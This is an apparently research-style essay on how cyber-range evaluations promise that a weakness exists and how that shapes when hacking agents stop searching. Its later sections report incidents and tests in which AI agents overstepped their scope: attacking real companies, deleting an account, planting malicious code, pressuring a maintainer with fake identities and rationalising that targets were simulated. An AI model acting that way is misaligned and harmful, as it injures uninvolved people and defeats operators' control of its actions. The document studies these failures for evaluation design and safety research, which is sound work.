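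Prevalence can rise even when the networks don't change, because a more capable model makes it possible to break into some targets that nobody could break into before. Other developers soon catch up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as Mythos Preview's equal on a range of cyber benchmarks. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, which lowers prevalence again. Today's figure would therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

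### "Almost every network has a flaw"

Someone who builds planted ranges could argue that the existence guarantee is no cause for concern because it is nearly always true of real networks too. Rapid7's testers found a vulnerability in 96% of their network and application tests, and every professional in Lin and colleagues' study found at least one critical vulnerability.

The 96% figure counts any vulnerability at all. In external tests, the most common finding by far was weak encryption of connections, which can help an attacker who is already able to eavesdrop. Rapid7 reports that testers could rarely use such weaknesses to enter the internal network. These weaknesses are often marginal, and the existence guarantee implies much more than a marginal weakness. When the objective is to reach the internal network from the internet, the figure drops to 21%. The Medicaid audits similarly produced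 53 findings but no easy way to compromise the systems.

The argument that real networks usually contain a way in is stronger for an attacker who starts inside. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the agent starts with a foothold in a corporate network and must reach protected data. In Rapid7's internal tests, testers collected sensitive information 87% of the time. On those old figures, a range of this type only modestly exaggerates how often a way in exists. An agent that relied on the guarantee would still be wrong in about one network in eight, and more often about individual hosts, most of which may hold nothing useful even when the network has a way in.

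### Attackers who choose their targets

Another defence of planted tests is that many criminals do not care whose network they break into. They try many networks and exploit the weak ones. A test on a vulnerable network then measures the skill that matters, because attackers will spend their time on vulnerable networks.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If an attacker tries *n* unrelated networks, each with a chance *p* of having a way in that this attacker can use, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 21% chance each, ten networks give a 91% chance of at least one success. An automated attack that works on only one target in a thousand is almost certain to work somewhere if it tries ten thousand. Rapid7 similarly describes routine automated attacks as constant and opportunistic, with no planning aimed at a particular victim.

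For this threat, then, a planted range measures something important, but it doesn't test how well an agent chooses among targets. An attacker with ten networks to try and a limited budget has to decide when to give up on one and move to the next. An agent gets no practice at that decision, and no credit for making it well, on a range that always has a way in. Two agents with the same score on a planted range could differ greatly as mass attackers if one dropped hopeless targets after an hour and the other worked on them for a week.

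The argument fits much less well when the attacker wants one particular target. The Bank of England describes state-backed groups and skilled criminals who run long campaigns against chosen organisations, and its tests imitate them. If such a group finds no flaw in a bank's own systems, it is more likely to look for another way into the same bank than to switch to a badly defended retailer. The most common scenarios the Bank encounters involve suppliers, deceived staff and malicious insiders. Most ranges leave out these routes, so an agent's score on a planted technical path could be a poor guide to the danger.

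Defenders cannot choose their target either. A company that hires a penetration tester or runs an agent on its own network wants to know about that network. If the network has no usable way in, the company needs the agent to be able to report that.

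## How the chance that nothing is there changes the length of a search

An agent that has found nothing on a network has to decide when to stop looking. The best time to stop depends on how likely a weakness was at the start, how quickly the agent would have found one, what a weakness is worth and what an hour of searching costs. Mathematicians solved much of this problem in the 1960s, for a searcher looking for an object that might be hidden in one of several boxes. The existence guarantee is the special case in which the object is certain to be in one of the boxes.

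### What a failed search reveals

Suppose that 30 out of 100 similar targets have a usable weakness. Where a weakness exists, an agent finds it at a steady rate of 0.1 per hour, so it needs ten hours on average. After ten hours on each target, the agent will have found about 19 of the 30 weaknesses. About 11 of the remaining 81 targets still have one, so the chance that any one of them has a weakness has fallen from 30% to about 14%.

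To put this in general terms, let *p* be the chance at the start that a weakness exists, and λ the rate at which the agent finds an existing one. The detection curve is the chance that the agent has found an existing weakness, as a function of the effort spent. With a steady rate, it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*) after *t* hours, the same curve that Nakai (1982), in *Optimal Search for an Object with a Random Lifetime*, uses for a search of a single box. The agent fails for *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*) if there is a weakness, and with certainty if there is none. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a weakness exists after *t* hours of failure is

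*p*·e^(−λ*t*) / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^(−λ*t*))

The numerator represents targets with a weakness the agent has not yet found, and the denominator adds the targets that have no weakness.

Under the guarantee, *p* is 1. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so the chance that a weakness exists stays at 100% however long the agent fails. The agent can still learn from failure where the weakness is not, or that it must be a difficult one, but failure gives the agent no reason to doubt that a weakness exists.

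A failed search is also little evidence that nothing is there when the searcher is weak. If a model's λ is close to zero, e^(−λ*t*) stays close to 1 and the chance of a weakness hardly moves from *p*. On Zero Energy, the range in which AISI deliberately planted no route, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Someone who saw only Sol's results might have thought the network had no weakness, although Sol would probably have failed either way.

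### When searching stops paying

In the next hour, the agent's chance of success is roughly the current chance that a weakness exists, multiplied by λ. If a weakness is worth *V*, the expected return is that product times *V*. The agent should continue while the return exceeds the hourly cost *c*, which means while the chance that a weakness exists is above *c*/(λ*V*). With a steady λ, each failed hour lowers the return, so once it falls below *c* it stays below. Iida's *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* (1984) studies a more general version with several boxes, a running cost and a reward for each box.

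If *p* = 0.3, λ = 0.1 per hour, a weakness is worth $2,000 and searching costs $20 per hour, the threshold is 20/(0.1 × 2,000), or 0.10. The agent should stop after about 13.5 hours without a find, when the chance that a weakness exists has fallen to that level. It will miss e^(−1.35), or about 26%, of the weaknesses that exist, because searching longer would cost more than its expected return.

The table varies the starting chance and the cost, and keeps λ and the value fixed.

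| Chance of a weakness at the start | Cost per hour | When to stop | Existing weaknesses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | Before starting | 100% |
| 30% | $20 | 13.5 hours | 26% |
| 30% | $10 | 21 hours | 12% |
| 60% | $20 | 26 hours | 7% |
| 90% | $20 | 44 hours | 1% |
| 99% | $20 | 68 hours | 0.1% |
| 100% | $20 | Never | 0% |

Even slight doubt about a promise that a weakness exists makes a big practical difference to how long an agent should search. An agent that is 99% sure the weakness exists should give up after 68 hours, while one that is completely sure should never stop.

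The costs here are invented but plausible. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, or a little over $9 per hour. A set-up error gave the model a head start, which may have shortened the run but should affect the hourly cost less. A company would also have to pay people to supervise the agent and check its findings.

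We can use the same numbers to calculate what it costs an agent to wrongly believe that every target has a weakness. Suppose it searches 100 targets, of which 30 have a weakness, with a limit of 100 hours on each. With the false belief, it will find practically all 30 weaknesses, worth $60,000, but spend about $146,000, nearly all of it on the 70 clean targets. If it knows the true prevalence and stops after 13.5 hours on each target, it will find about 22 weaknesses, worth $44,000, and spend about $23,000.

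If an agent faces no penalty for using tokens and gets no reward for stopping early, *c* is effectively zero and so is the threshold. The agent should then use its whole budget on any target that might have a weakness, however unlikely that is. So an agent that searches a range to the last token may believe the promise, or it may just have no reason to save effort.

### Giving up on a weakness that exists

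In the table's last row, the agent knows how hard the weakness is to find. Suppose instead that a weakness certainly exists, but that half of all weaknesses are easy to find, with λ = 0.5 per hour, and half are hard, with λ = 0.005. At the start, the average rate is about 0.25 per hour, and an hour of searching is worth about $505. After ten hours of failure, the weakness is almost certainly a hard one, because the agent would have had a more than 99% chance of finding an easy one by then. The expected return has fallen to about $17 per hour, less than the $20 cost.

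The agent should have stopped slightly earlier, after about 9.3 hours. By then it has found 99% of the easy weaknesses but fewer than 5% of the hard ones, so it misses nearly half of the total. It should still stop, even though it is rightly certain that a weakness exists, because searching for a hard one never returns more than $10 per hour. If a weakness were worth $5,000, that search would return $25 per hour, and the agent should never stop.

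At the extreme, λ is zero and the agent will never find the weakness. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* includes an "unsearchable" location that may hold the object. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, notes that a chance of the object being in none of the boxes is equivalent to adding a box in which the searcher always overlooks it. For deciding when to stop, a target with no weakness is therefore the same as one whose weakness the agent can never find. Even an agent that has been truthfully promised a weakness has grounds to stop if it doubts that it could ever find it. The promise would justify searching for ever only if it also guaranteed that the agent was able to find the weakness.

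Tasks that people set for language models often vary widely in difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 prompts designed to make models produce harmful output. On each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially with the number of attempts, much like the search with a steady λ. The average over all of them usually drops much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) after *k* attempts, where *b* is a constant. This is because the easy ones soon succeed, and most of the remaining failures come from a small group with a tiny chance of success per attempt. The exception was a small Llama model, which had no such group because the attackers succeeded on every prompt within their budget.

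If failures follow that pattern, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *k* failures is about *b*/*k*. If *b* is 0.5, a solution is worth $2,000 and each attempt costs $20, continuing stops being worthwhile after about 50 attempts, even though every problem has a solution. These were separate attempts, whereas a hacking agent on one long run can build on what it has learned.

A falling success rate also has more than one possible cause. The remaining weaknesses may be harder, or the agent may be getting worse as the run goes on, perhaps because it keeps pursuing a mistaken idea. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a similar ambiguity in curves that plot agents' success against task length. Zhao proves that many of these curves could come from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure, with a different risk for each task. Those curves therefore don't show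 on their own that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, as some researchers had concluded. Running each task several times helps distinguish the two explanations, because if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. In a search, the cause of the decline affects whether to start again, since a fresh start may rescue an agent that is stuck on a bad idea but won't make a hard weakness easier.

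### Searching many hosts

On a network, the agent also has to choose where to look. Ross describes an earlier result by the mathematician David Blackwell for an object that is certain to be in one of the boxes. To minimize the expected cost, the searcher should always look in the box with the highest value of *αp*/*c*, where *p* is the current chance that the object is in that box, *α* is the chance that one search would find it if it is there, and *c* is the cost of that search. After each failure, the searcher lowers *p* for the box just searched, raises it for the others and compares the values of *αp*/*c* again.

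How the others rise depends on what the agent has been promised. If hosts are independent and nobody has promised anything, ruling some of them out leaves the chance for the rest unchanged. Now suppose that ten such hosts each have a 10% chance of a weakness, and promise that the network has at least one somewhere. If *q* is the original chance for each host and *m* hosts remain after the agent has ruled out the others, the chance for each remaining host is

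*q* / (1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*)

If an agent has been promised that there is something to find, its chance of finding it on the next host is about 15% at the start, 24% after five hosts have turned up nothing, and 100% on the last host if all the others have failed. Each failure leads this agent to expect more from the remaining hosts, whereas an agent without the promise would come to think that the network was clean.

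The effect is much weaker on a large network. If each of 100 hosts has a 10% chance of having a weakness, at least one weakness is nearly certain anyway, so the promise adds almost no information. After the agent has ruled out 80 hosts, the chance for each remaining host has risen only to about 11%. The promise therefore changes the search most when the network is small or weaknesses are rare.

An agent can seldom rule out a host completely. Suppose that exactly one of ten equally likely hosts has a weakness, and the agent spends 13.5 hours on each of nine hosts without finding it, with λ = 0.1. Each search had a 26% chance of missing the weakness if it was there. The chance that the weakness is on the tenth host is now about 30%, compared with 100% if the searches had been perfect. The remaining 70% is spread over the nine hosts already searched, so the agent will eventually have to go back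 to them.

Weaknesses on the hosts of a real network are also unlikely to be independent, because the same people often maintain many of the hosts. If half of all organisations are careless, with weaknesses on 20% of their hosts, and half are careful, with weaknesses on 1%, the first host the agent examines has a 10.5% chance of a weakness. If the agent fully checks ten hosts and finds nothing, the organisation is probably a careful one, and the chance for the next host drops to about 3%. Under the existence guarantee, the same failures would raise the chance for the remaining hosts. An agent that has practised only on ranges could wrongly raise its estimate on a real network too.

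Ross adds a reward for finding the object and lets the searcher quit. One of his examples shows why an agent with several hosts cannot always decide whether to quit by considering only the next search. In hacking terms, there are two hosts, each search costs $50, and the weakness is worth $100. There is a 40% chance that the weakness is on the first host, where one search would certainly find it. There is a 60% chance that it is on the second, where a search would find it only 65% of the time. The expected return from one search is $40 on the first host and $39 on the second, so neither search seems worth $50.

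Starting the search is still profitable. If the first host turns out to be clean, the weakness must be on the second, where each search is now worth $65. An agent that checks the first host and then searches the second until it succeeds makes an average profit of $3.85. The plan is profitable only because of the guarantee that a weakness exists, which lets an agent that has ruled out the first host be certain the weakness is on the second. Suppose instead there were a 30% chance that neither host had a weakness, with the other chances reduced in proportion. After ruling out the first host, the agent would expect only about $38 from a search of the second, and the plan would lose money.

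Ross also proves a condition under which a searcher with the guarantee should never stop before finding the object. Each box contributes the cost of searching it divided by the product of the reward and the chance that a search finds the object if it is there. If these contributions total less than 1, some search is always worth making. With the earlier figures of $20 per hour, λ = 0.1 and a value of $2,000, each host contributes roughly 0.1, so on a network of up to nine hosts the agent should search until it succeeds. On a network with 20 equally likely hosts, the agent should not begin, even though it knows the weakness is there, because finding it would take 200 hours on average and cost $4,000, twice what it is worth.

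### Stopping when nobody knows the odds

All of these calculations need a value for *p*, which for real networks is mostly a guess. Software testers have a partial solution to a similar problem. In fuzzing, a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. When none of them has exposed a bug, the testers want to know the residual risk, which *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines as the chance that the next input triggers one. In a search for weaknesses, the corresponding quantity is the chance that a weakness exists multiplied by the rate of finding it. The stopping rule uses this product, so a tester who could estimate it directly would not need to know *p* or λ.

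A common way to estimate the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. It divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. If five behaviours have appeared exactly once in 10,000 inputs, the chance is about 5 in 10,000. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies this estimator to a campaign that has not found any vulnerabilities. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* covers tools that use what they learn during a campaign to choose later inputs. It explains that testers cannot estimate the residual risk of such a campaign directly, and proposes the chance of reaching new code as an upper limit. It also notes that some risk remains however long a campaign has run without an error.

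An upper limit on residual risk that is too high can make a tester search for longer than necessary. Lee and Böhme consider a tester who will stop once the residual risk is below a chosen level. With the older estimator, the tester would waste seven times as much time before stopping as with Lee and Böhme's estimator, whose typical error was a fifth as large.

A hacking agent could apply the same idea by tracking how often it still finds an unfamiliar service, page or response. If nothing new has appeared for hours, another hour of the same work will probably not reveal a weakness. The analogy is loose because a fuzzer can make millions of similar trials, while an agent makes far fewer and chooses each one deliberately. A lack of new discoveries may also mean only that the agent has run out of ideas, and a different agent might quickly find something. Still, the method lets the agent measure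 its progress on the actual target, without relying on anyone's promise about what the target contains.

### What AISI's success curves measure

AISI's tests provide the best available data on how success increases with effort. McFadyen and colleagues draw the curve by giving each attempt a score of zero until it succeeds and its final score from then on, then averaging over all attempts. For 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, the curves of all ten models were still rising at the limit.

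AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore yields about as many new successes as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but takes ten times as many additional tokens. One would expect returns to fall this rapidly with a mixture of easy and hard weaknesses, whereas a single steady λ would produce a curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

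Tasks with many steps have a different kind of curve. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If *F* is the height of the detection curve at the point where an agent has failed, the chance that a weakness exists becomes

*p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*)

When *F* is zero, this equals *p*. An agent that has not completed The Last Ones after 10 million tokens has therefore learned almost nothing from that fact alone, although it can learn from the steps it has completed. On a long attack path, an agent that considered only the chance of finishing in the next hour would never start, so it has to weigh the effort of the whole search against the chance of eventually succeeding.

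AISI builds its challenges to have solutions, so these curves show what happens when there is something to find. They estimate *F* and contain no information about *p*. If the set also included clean targets, the agent would score zero on them at every budget, and the whole curve would be lower. Its height would then depend on both prevalence and the agent's skill, as success rates in human penetration tests do.

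With a separate estimate of *p*, an evaluator could use the curves to judge how strongly a failed search suggests that a network has no way in. Suppose that 30% of similar networks have one. If the curve is at 80% for the budget the agent used, a failed search lowers the chance that this network has a way in to about 8%. If the curve is at 20%, the chance only falls to about 26%, which gives the client little reassurance.

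Clean targets would also change AISI's advice on budgets. AISI recommends measuring cost per success, a metric from the security firm Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI expects it to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise as agents spend more on runs that have already gone wrong, so evaluators can look for the budget where it is lowest. In the steady-rate example, cost per success is $200 at any budget if every target has a weakness. If only 30% do, it is about $1,050 with a limit of 13.5 hours and about $4,900 with a limit of 100 hours, because the agent uses the full allowance on every clean target. A budget chosen for planted ranges could therefore be wasteful on real networks. The best place to stop also depends on what the next success would cost, so it may not be where cost per success is lowest. At 13.5 hours, the next success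 would cost $2,000, the full value of a weakness.

A curve from a planted range also depends on how hard its builders made the weaknesses to find, and weaknesses on real networks may take more or less effort. AISI's results on Zero Energy avoid part of this problem because nobody designed the routes the models found. But AISI knows the network had a way in only because two models got through, and it has no comparable curve for networks on which every model has failed.

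## What agents do when the promised weakness cannot be found

In the calculations above, an agent can either keep searching or stop. Some agents that found nothing in their assigned target have instead looked for the weakness in systems outside the test, including systems that belonged to real people and companies. This has happened both when no solution existed and when the agent missed the solution or had been led to think it was off limits. Evaluators have since built tests in which the only solution lies outside the scope. These situations need separate treatment because an agent that misses a solution was not misled about its existence.

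### Tests with no solution

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a misconfiguration. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Agents may cheat on an impossible task for reasons other than its impossibility. Every model in AISI's analysis sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Some of these attempts, such as searching the internet for a published solution, could also be ways to save effort on a solvable task. It is not possible to tell how much the impossibility contributed from one impossible test without a solvable version to compare it with.

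In another case, the task became impossible partway through. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an internal research model that had worked on its assigned target for about 470 actions when the environment shut the target down, on schedule, after 24 hours. The model went looking for the target and reached real systems, because a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. It tested whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a sealed replica. It then took nearby machines for targets meant for other contestants and broke into one. About 750 actions after it discovered the shutdown, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

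The model kept to its task before the shutdown and widened its search afterwards, which suggests that losing the target mattered. Replays of the transcript are more informative. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it was deciding whether the internet was real, and showed the model only clear evidence that the internet was real. In these replays, the model never attacked the real systems, but it always began looking for another simulated target. It apparently accepted that these systems were off limits, but still expected to find a valid target somewhere.

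Anthropic thinks this mistake was more likely because the model had no way to abandon the task. In many replays that offered an exit command, the model did abandon it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked outside systems, after first trying to abort an impossible task.

### Solutions that agents missed

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company. It soon found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about the company in four separate runs.

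Anthropic reports no fault in the assigned target, so the flag was presumably still there. While going through the real company's user list, the model reasoned that the challenge's creator had added a user as the flag. It was applying the existence guarantee to a network where nobody had planted anything.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how such a mix-up can arise. The firm's engineers gave a company in a test a name they believed was fictional, but it matched a real domain, and a few models attacked that domain. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The late timing is consistent with agents looking elsewhere after failing to break into the assigned target, although a longer run also gives an agent more time to make any kind of mistake.

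AISI's incident of July 2026 is harder to classify. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

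In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

The challenge had a solution within the scope, although the prompt error described earlier led some agents to think otherwise. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" methods. But it does not think the error fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Comparing the rate of misconduct with and without the faulty prompt would help, but there are only 10 such runs, nine of them by one model, so the result would be rough.

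The July rate, about 1 run in 12, is far higher than Irregular's. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, the challenge was hard, and more than a third of the runs used a model that proved unusually prone to this behaviour in later tests.

### Tests built to have no solution within the scope

After its incidents, Anthropic built a test from contest tasks whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. The internet in the test is simulated, and another AI model, the auditor, invents the results of the agent's actions and can steer the scenario. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

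*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's later tests of eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. The agent begins each run with notes on earlier attempts, all of which failed. In one scenario, the notes cover 19 hours of work and rate most remaining ideas as unlikely to succeed. The agent therefore has some reason to think it has exhausted the permitted routes, whether or not it has. The researchers recorded how far each agent went towards attacking an outsider, with an attempt to deliver malicious code as the final stage.

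| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | Not reported |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
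| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |

The columns measure different things, which may explain much of the gap between them. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs in AISI's test, which alone would count as severely harmful in Anthropic's test. It delivered malicious code in only 8% of runs, and it often ran out of room for its long reasoning before it could go further. Anthropic's auditor also tries to bring out bad behaviour, so the company expects higher rates from it than from a fixed environment.

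Mythos 5 was well ahead of the others in both tests, and the differences between models were large even though their situations were similar. An unsolvable task is therefore not enough to make an agent attack outsiders. The tests do not show how much it contributes, because neither included otherwise identical runs with an easy solution within the scope.

The behaviour also occurs outside hacking, in software engineering, data work and system administration. Anthropic set tasks in these areas that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its isolated environment. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

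### When the model is right that the test is simulated

In Anthropic's test, every model that did something severely harmful had first expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. These beliefs were correct, and an agent that attacks people because it has worked out that they are invented is less worrying than one that attacks real people.

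The same problem affects AISI's 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. The figure may therefore overstate how often it would do this on the real internet, although its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

For the newer Anthropic models, the error could go in the opposite direction, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for its successors reflects better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

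The real incidents make the results harder to explain away. In July, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated and attacked them. When the same model attacks an invented maintainer and gives the same excuse, it is not very reassuring that the excuse is true this time.

### Reasoning from the guarantee

AISI's replays of the July run contain the most direct evidence that the existence guarantee influenced the agent's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues repeatedly asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and sorted the invalid arguments in its answers into 15 types. In 34% of answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable or reliable, so the maintainer must be part of it. One answer included the line "A designed exercise needs a designed way in." In 26% of answers, it argued that the other routes looked blocked.

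The researchers call this circular because it assumes that the route through the maintainer is part of the exercise. But it is also close to the reasoning by elimination that works well on a small range. It fails badly when an agent overestimates how likely its search was to find a route. Suppose an agent is certain that a designed way in exists, and at first gives a 1% chance that it runs through an outsider. If the agent thinks its search would have found any ordinary route 99% of the time, a failed search raises that 1% to about 50%. If the search would really have found only 80% of ordinary routes, the correct figure is about 5%.

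Without the guarantee, even the overconfident agent's estimate of the chance of a route through an outsider would not reach 50%. If it began with a 50% chance that there was no way in, and divided the rest in the same proportions, the same failure would leave that estimate at about 1%, and the most likely explanation would be that there was nothing to find. An agent that took the guarantee to cover only routes within the scope would start with an estimate of zero, and further failures would not raise it.

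Mythos 5 gave these arguments in reply to a direct question, so they may not be what led it to attack. It also used other arguments more often. In 90% of answers, it pointed to a file showing that the maintainer's project used an AI coding tool, as real programmers commonly do.

### Persistence

AISI lists the agent's persistence first among the causes of the July incident. The system prompt encouraged that persistence by advising the agent not to give up, and sample prompts from the 100 scenarios contain the same advice. But in those scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, so the advice cannot be the whole cause.

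An agent's own recent work also seems to make it more likely to continue. Anthropic studied this in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a test. The company replayed moments close to the harmful actions, with and without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

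Persistence explains why an agent keeps working but not why it moves on to somebody else's system, since it could just as well have searched its assigned target again. To move on, the agent also had to treat the other system as part of the task or disregard the limits.

### Belief in a simulation

Mythos 5 usually justified its attack on the maintainer by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. If this belief had been driving the attack, correcting it should have made the agent stop. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July run with up to 16 corrections to the agent's notes, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It kept attacking in every replay,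 even with all 16 corrections. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. Anthropic found something similar in the software library incident. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the run separately, they judged 79% of the evidence to be signs of a real system. During the run, however, the model clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

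The internal research model's behaviour depended more on whether it believed the situation was real. Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had recognised the real company. The model always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. Opus 4.7 did not need to believe the internet was simulated to continue. When asked, it agreed in 89% of answers that its target was a real company.

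### Unclear scope

Opus 4.7 misjudged what it had permission to do. It thought the real company most likely had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the prompts in its incidents specified which systems were in scope.

Replays confirmed that permission affected this model's behavior more than whether the target was real. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

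Adding one sentence also greatly reduced out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios that had most often led the model out of scope and added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with out-of-scope attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The tasks were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that unclear scope caused many of the attacks in those scenarios.

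It does not account for all of them. In the original version of the same scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. Souly and colleagues also found that it sometimes attacked targets it had already classified as out of scope. One of its justifications was that this was the only route left, but that is a reason to break the rules only if the agent assumes some route must work.

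### Training that rewarded shortcuts

The differences between models that faced the same tasks suggest that training matters, and Anthropic has some experimental evidence of this. It built a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the simulation, the agent receives a task it cannot complete honestly. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested, including Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated company. However, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating for reward attacked it in 38% of runs.

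Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 needed training tasks that teach a model to respect limits, including impossible tasks that reward only accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the second because employees found it much more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of the model from midway through training on more tasks of this kind. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

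Some of Mythos 5's ordinary training tasks were also accidentally impossible because the intended solution was unavailable. The model sometimes responded by guessing passwords or inventing data, and excused this by saying the website was simulated. Anthropic found such excuses for bad behaviour in about 0.025% of training episodes. The excuses became less common during training, so the company doubts that training consistently rewarded them.

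## How agents decide to stop, and what helps them stop

An agent that has run out of permitted routes does not have to look for forbidden ones. It can stop, if the harness lets it. A run on a test network can end in four ways:

- The agent reaches the objective.
- The agent uses up its budget of tokens, turns or hours.
- The agent ends the run with a null report.
- The agent issues an exit command to abandon the task, for example because the target has broken down.

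On most planted ranges, only the first two are available or rewarded. Some harnesses, including those of Wan and of Wang and colleagues, let an agent finish early, but an agent that does so without succeeding scores no better than one that ran out of tokens. On a range that gives credit for each completed step, such as The Last Ones, an agent can only lose points by stopping early.

The four incidents that Anthropic investigated happened in contest-style tests, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Most of the runs ended for reasons that had little to do with the models' own decisions. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package for the public software library when its session timed out. Opus 4.7 stopped attacking the real company once the company's system no longer responded. The early version of Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens. Only the internal research model stopped because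 it had recognised a real company.

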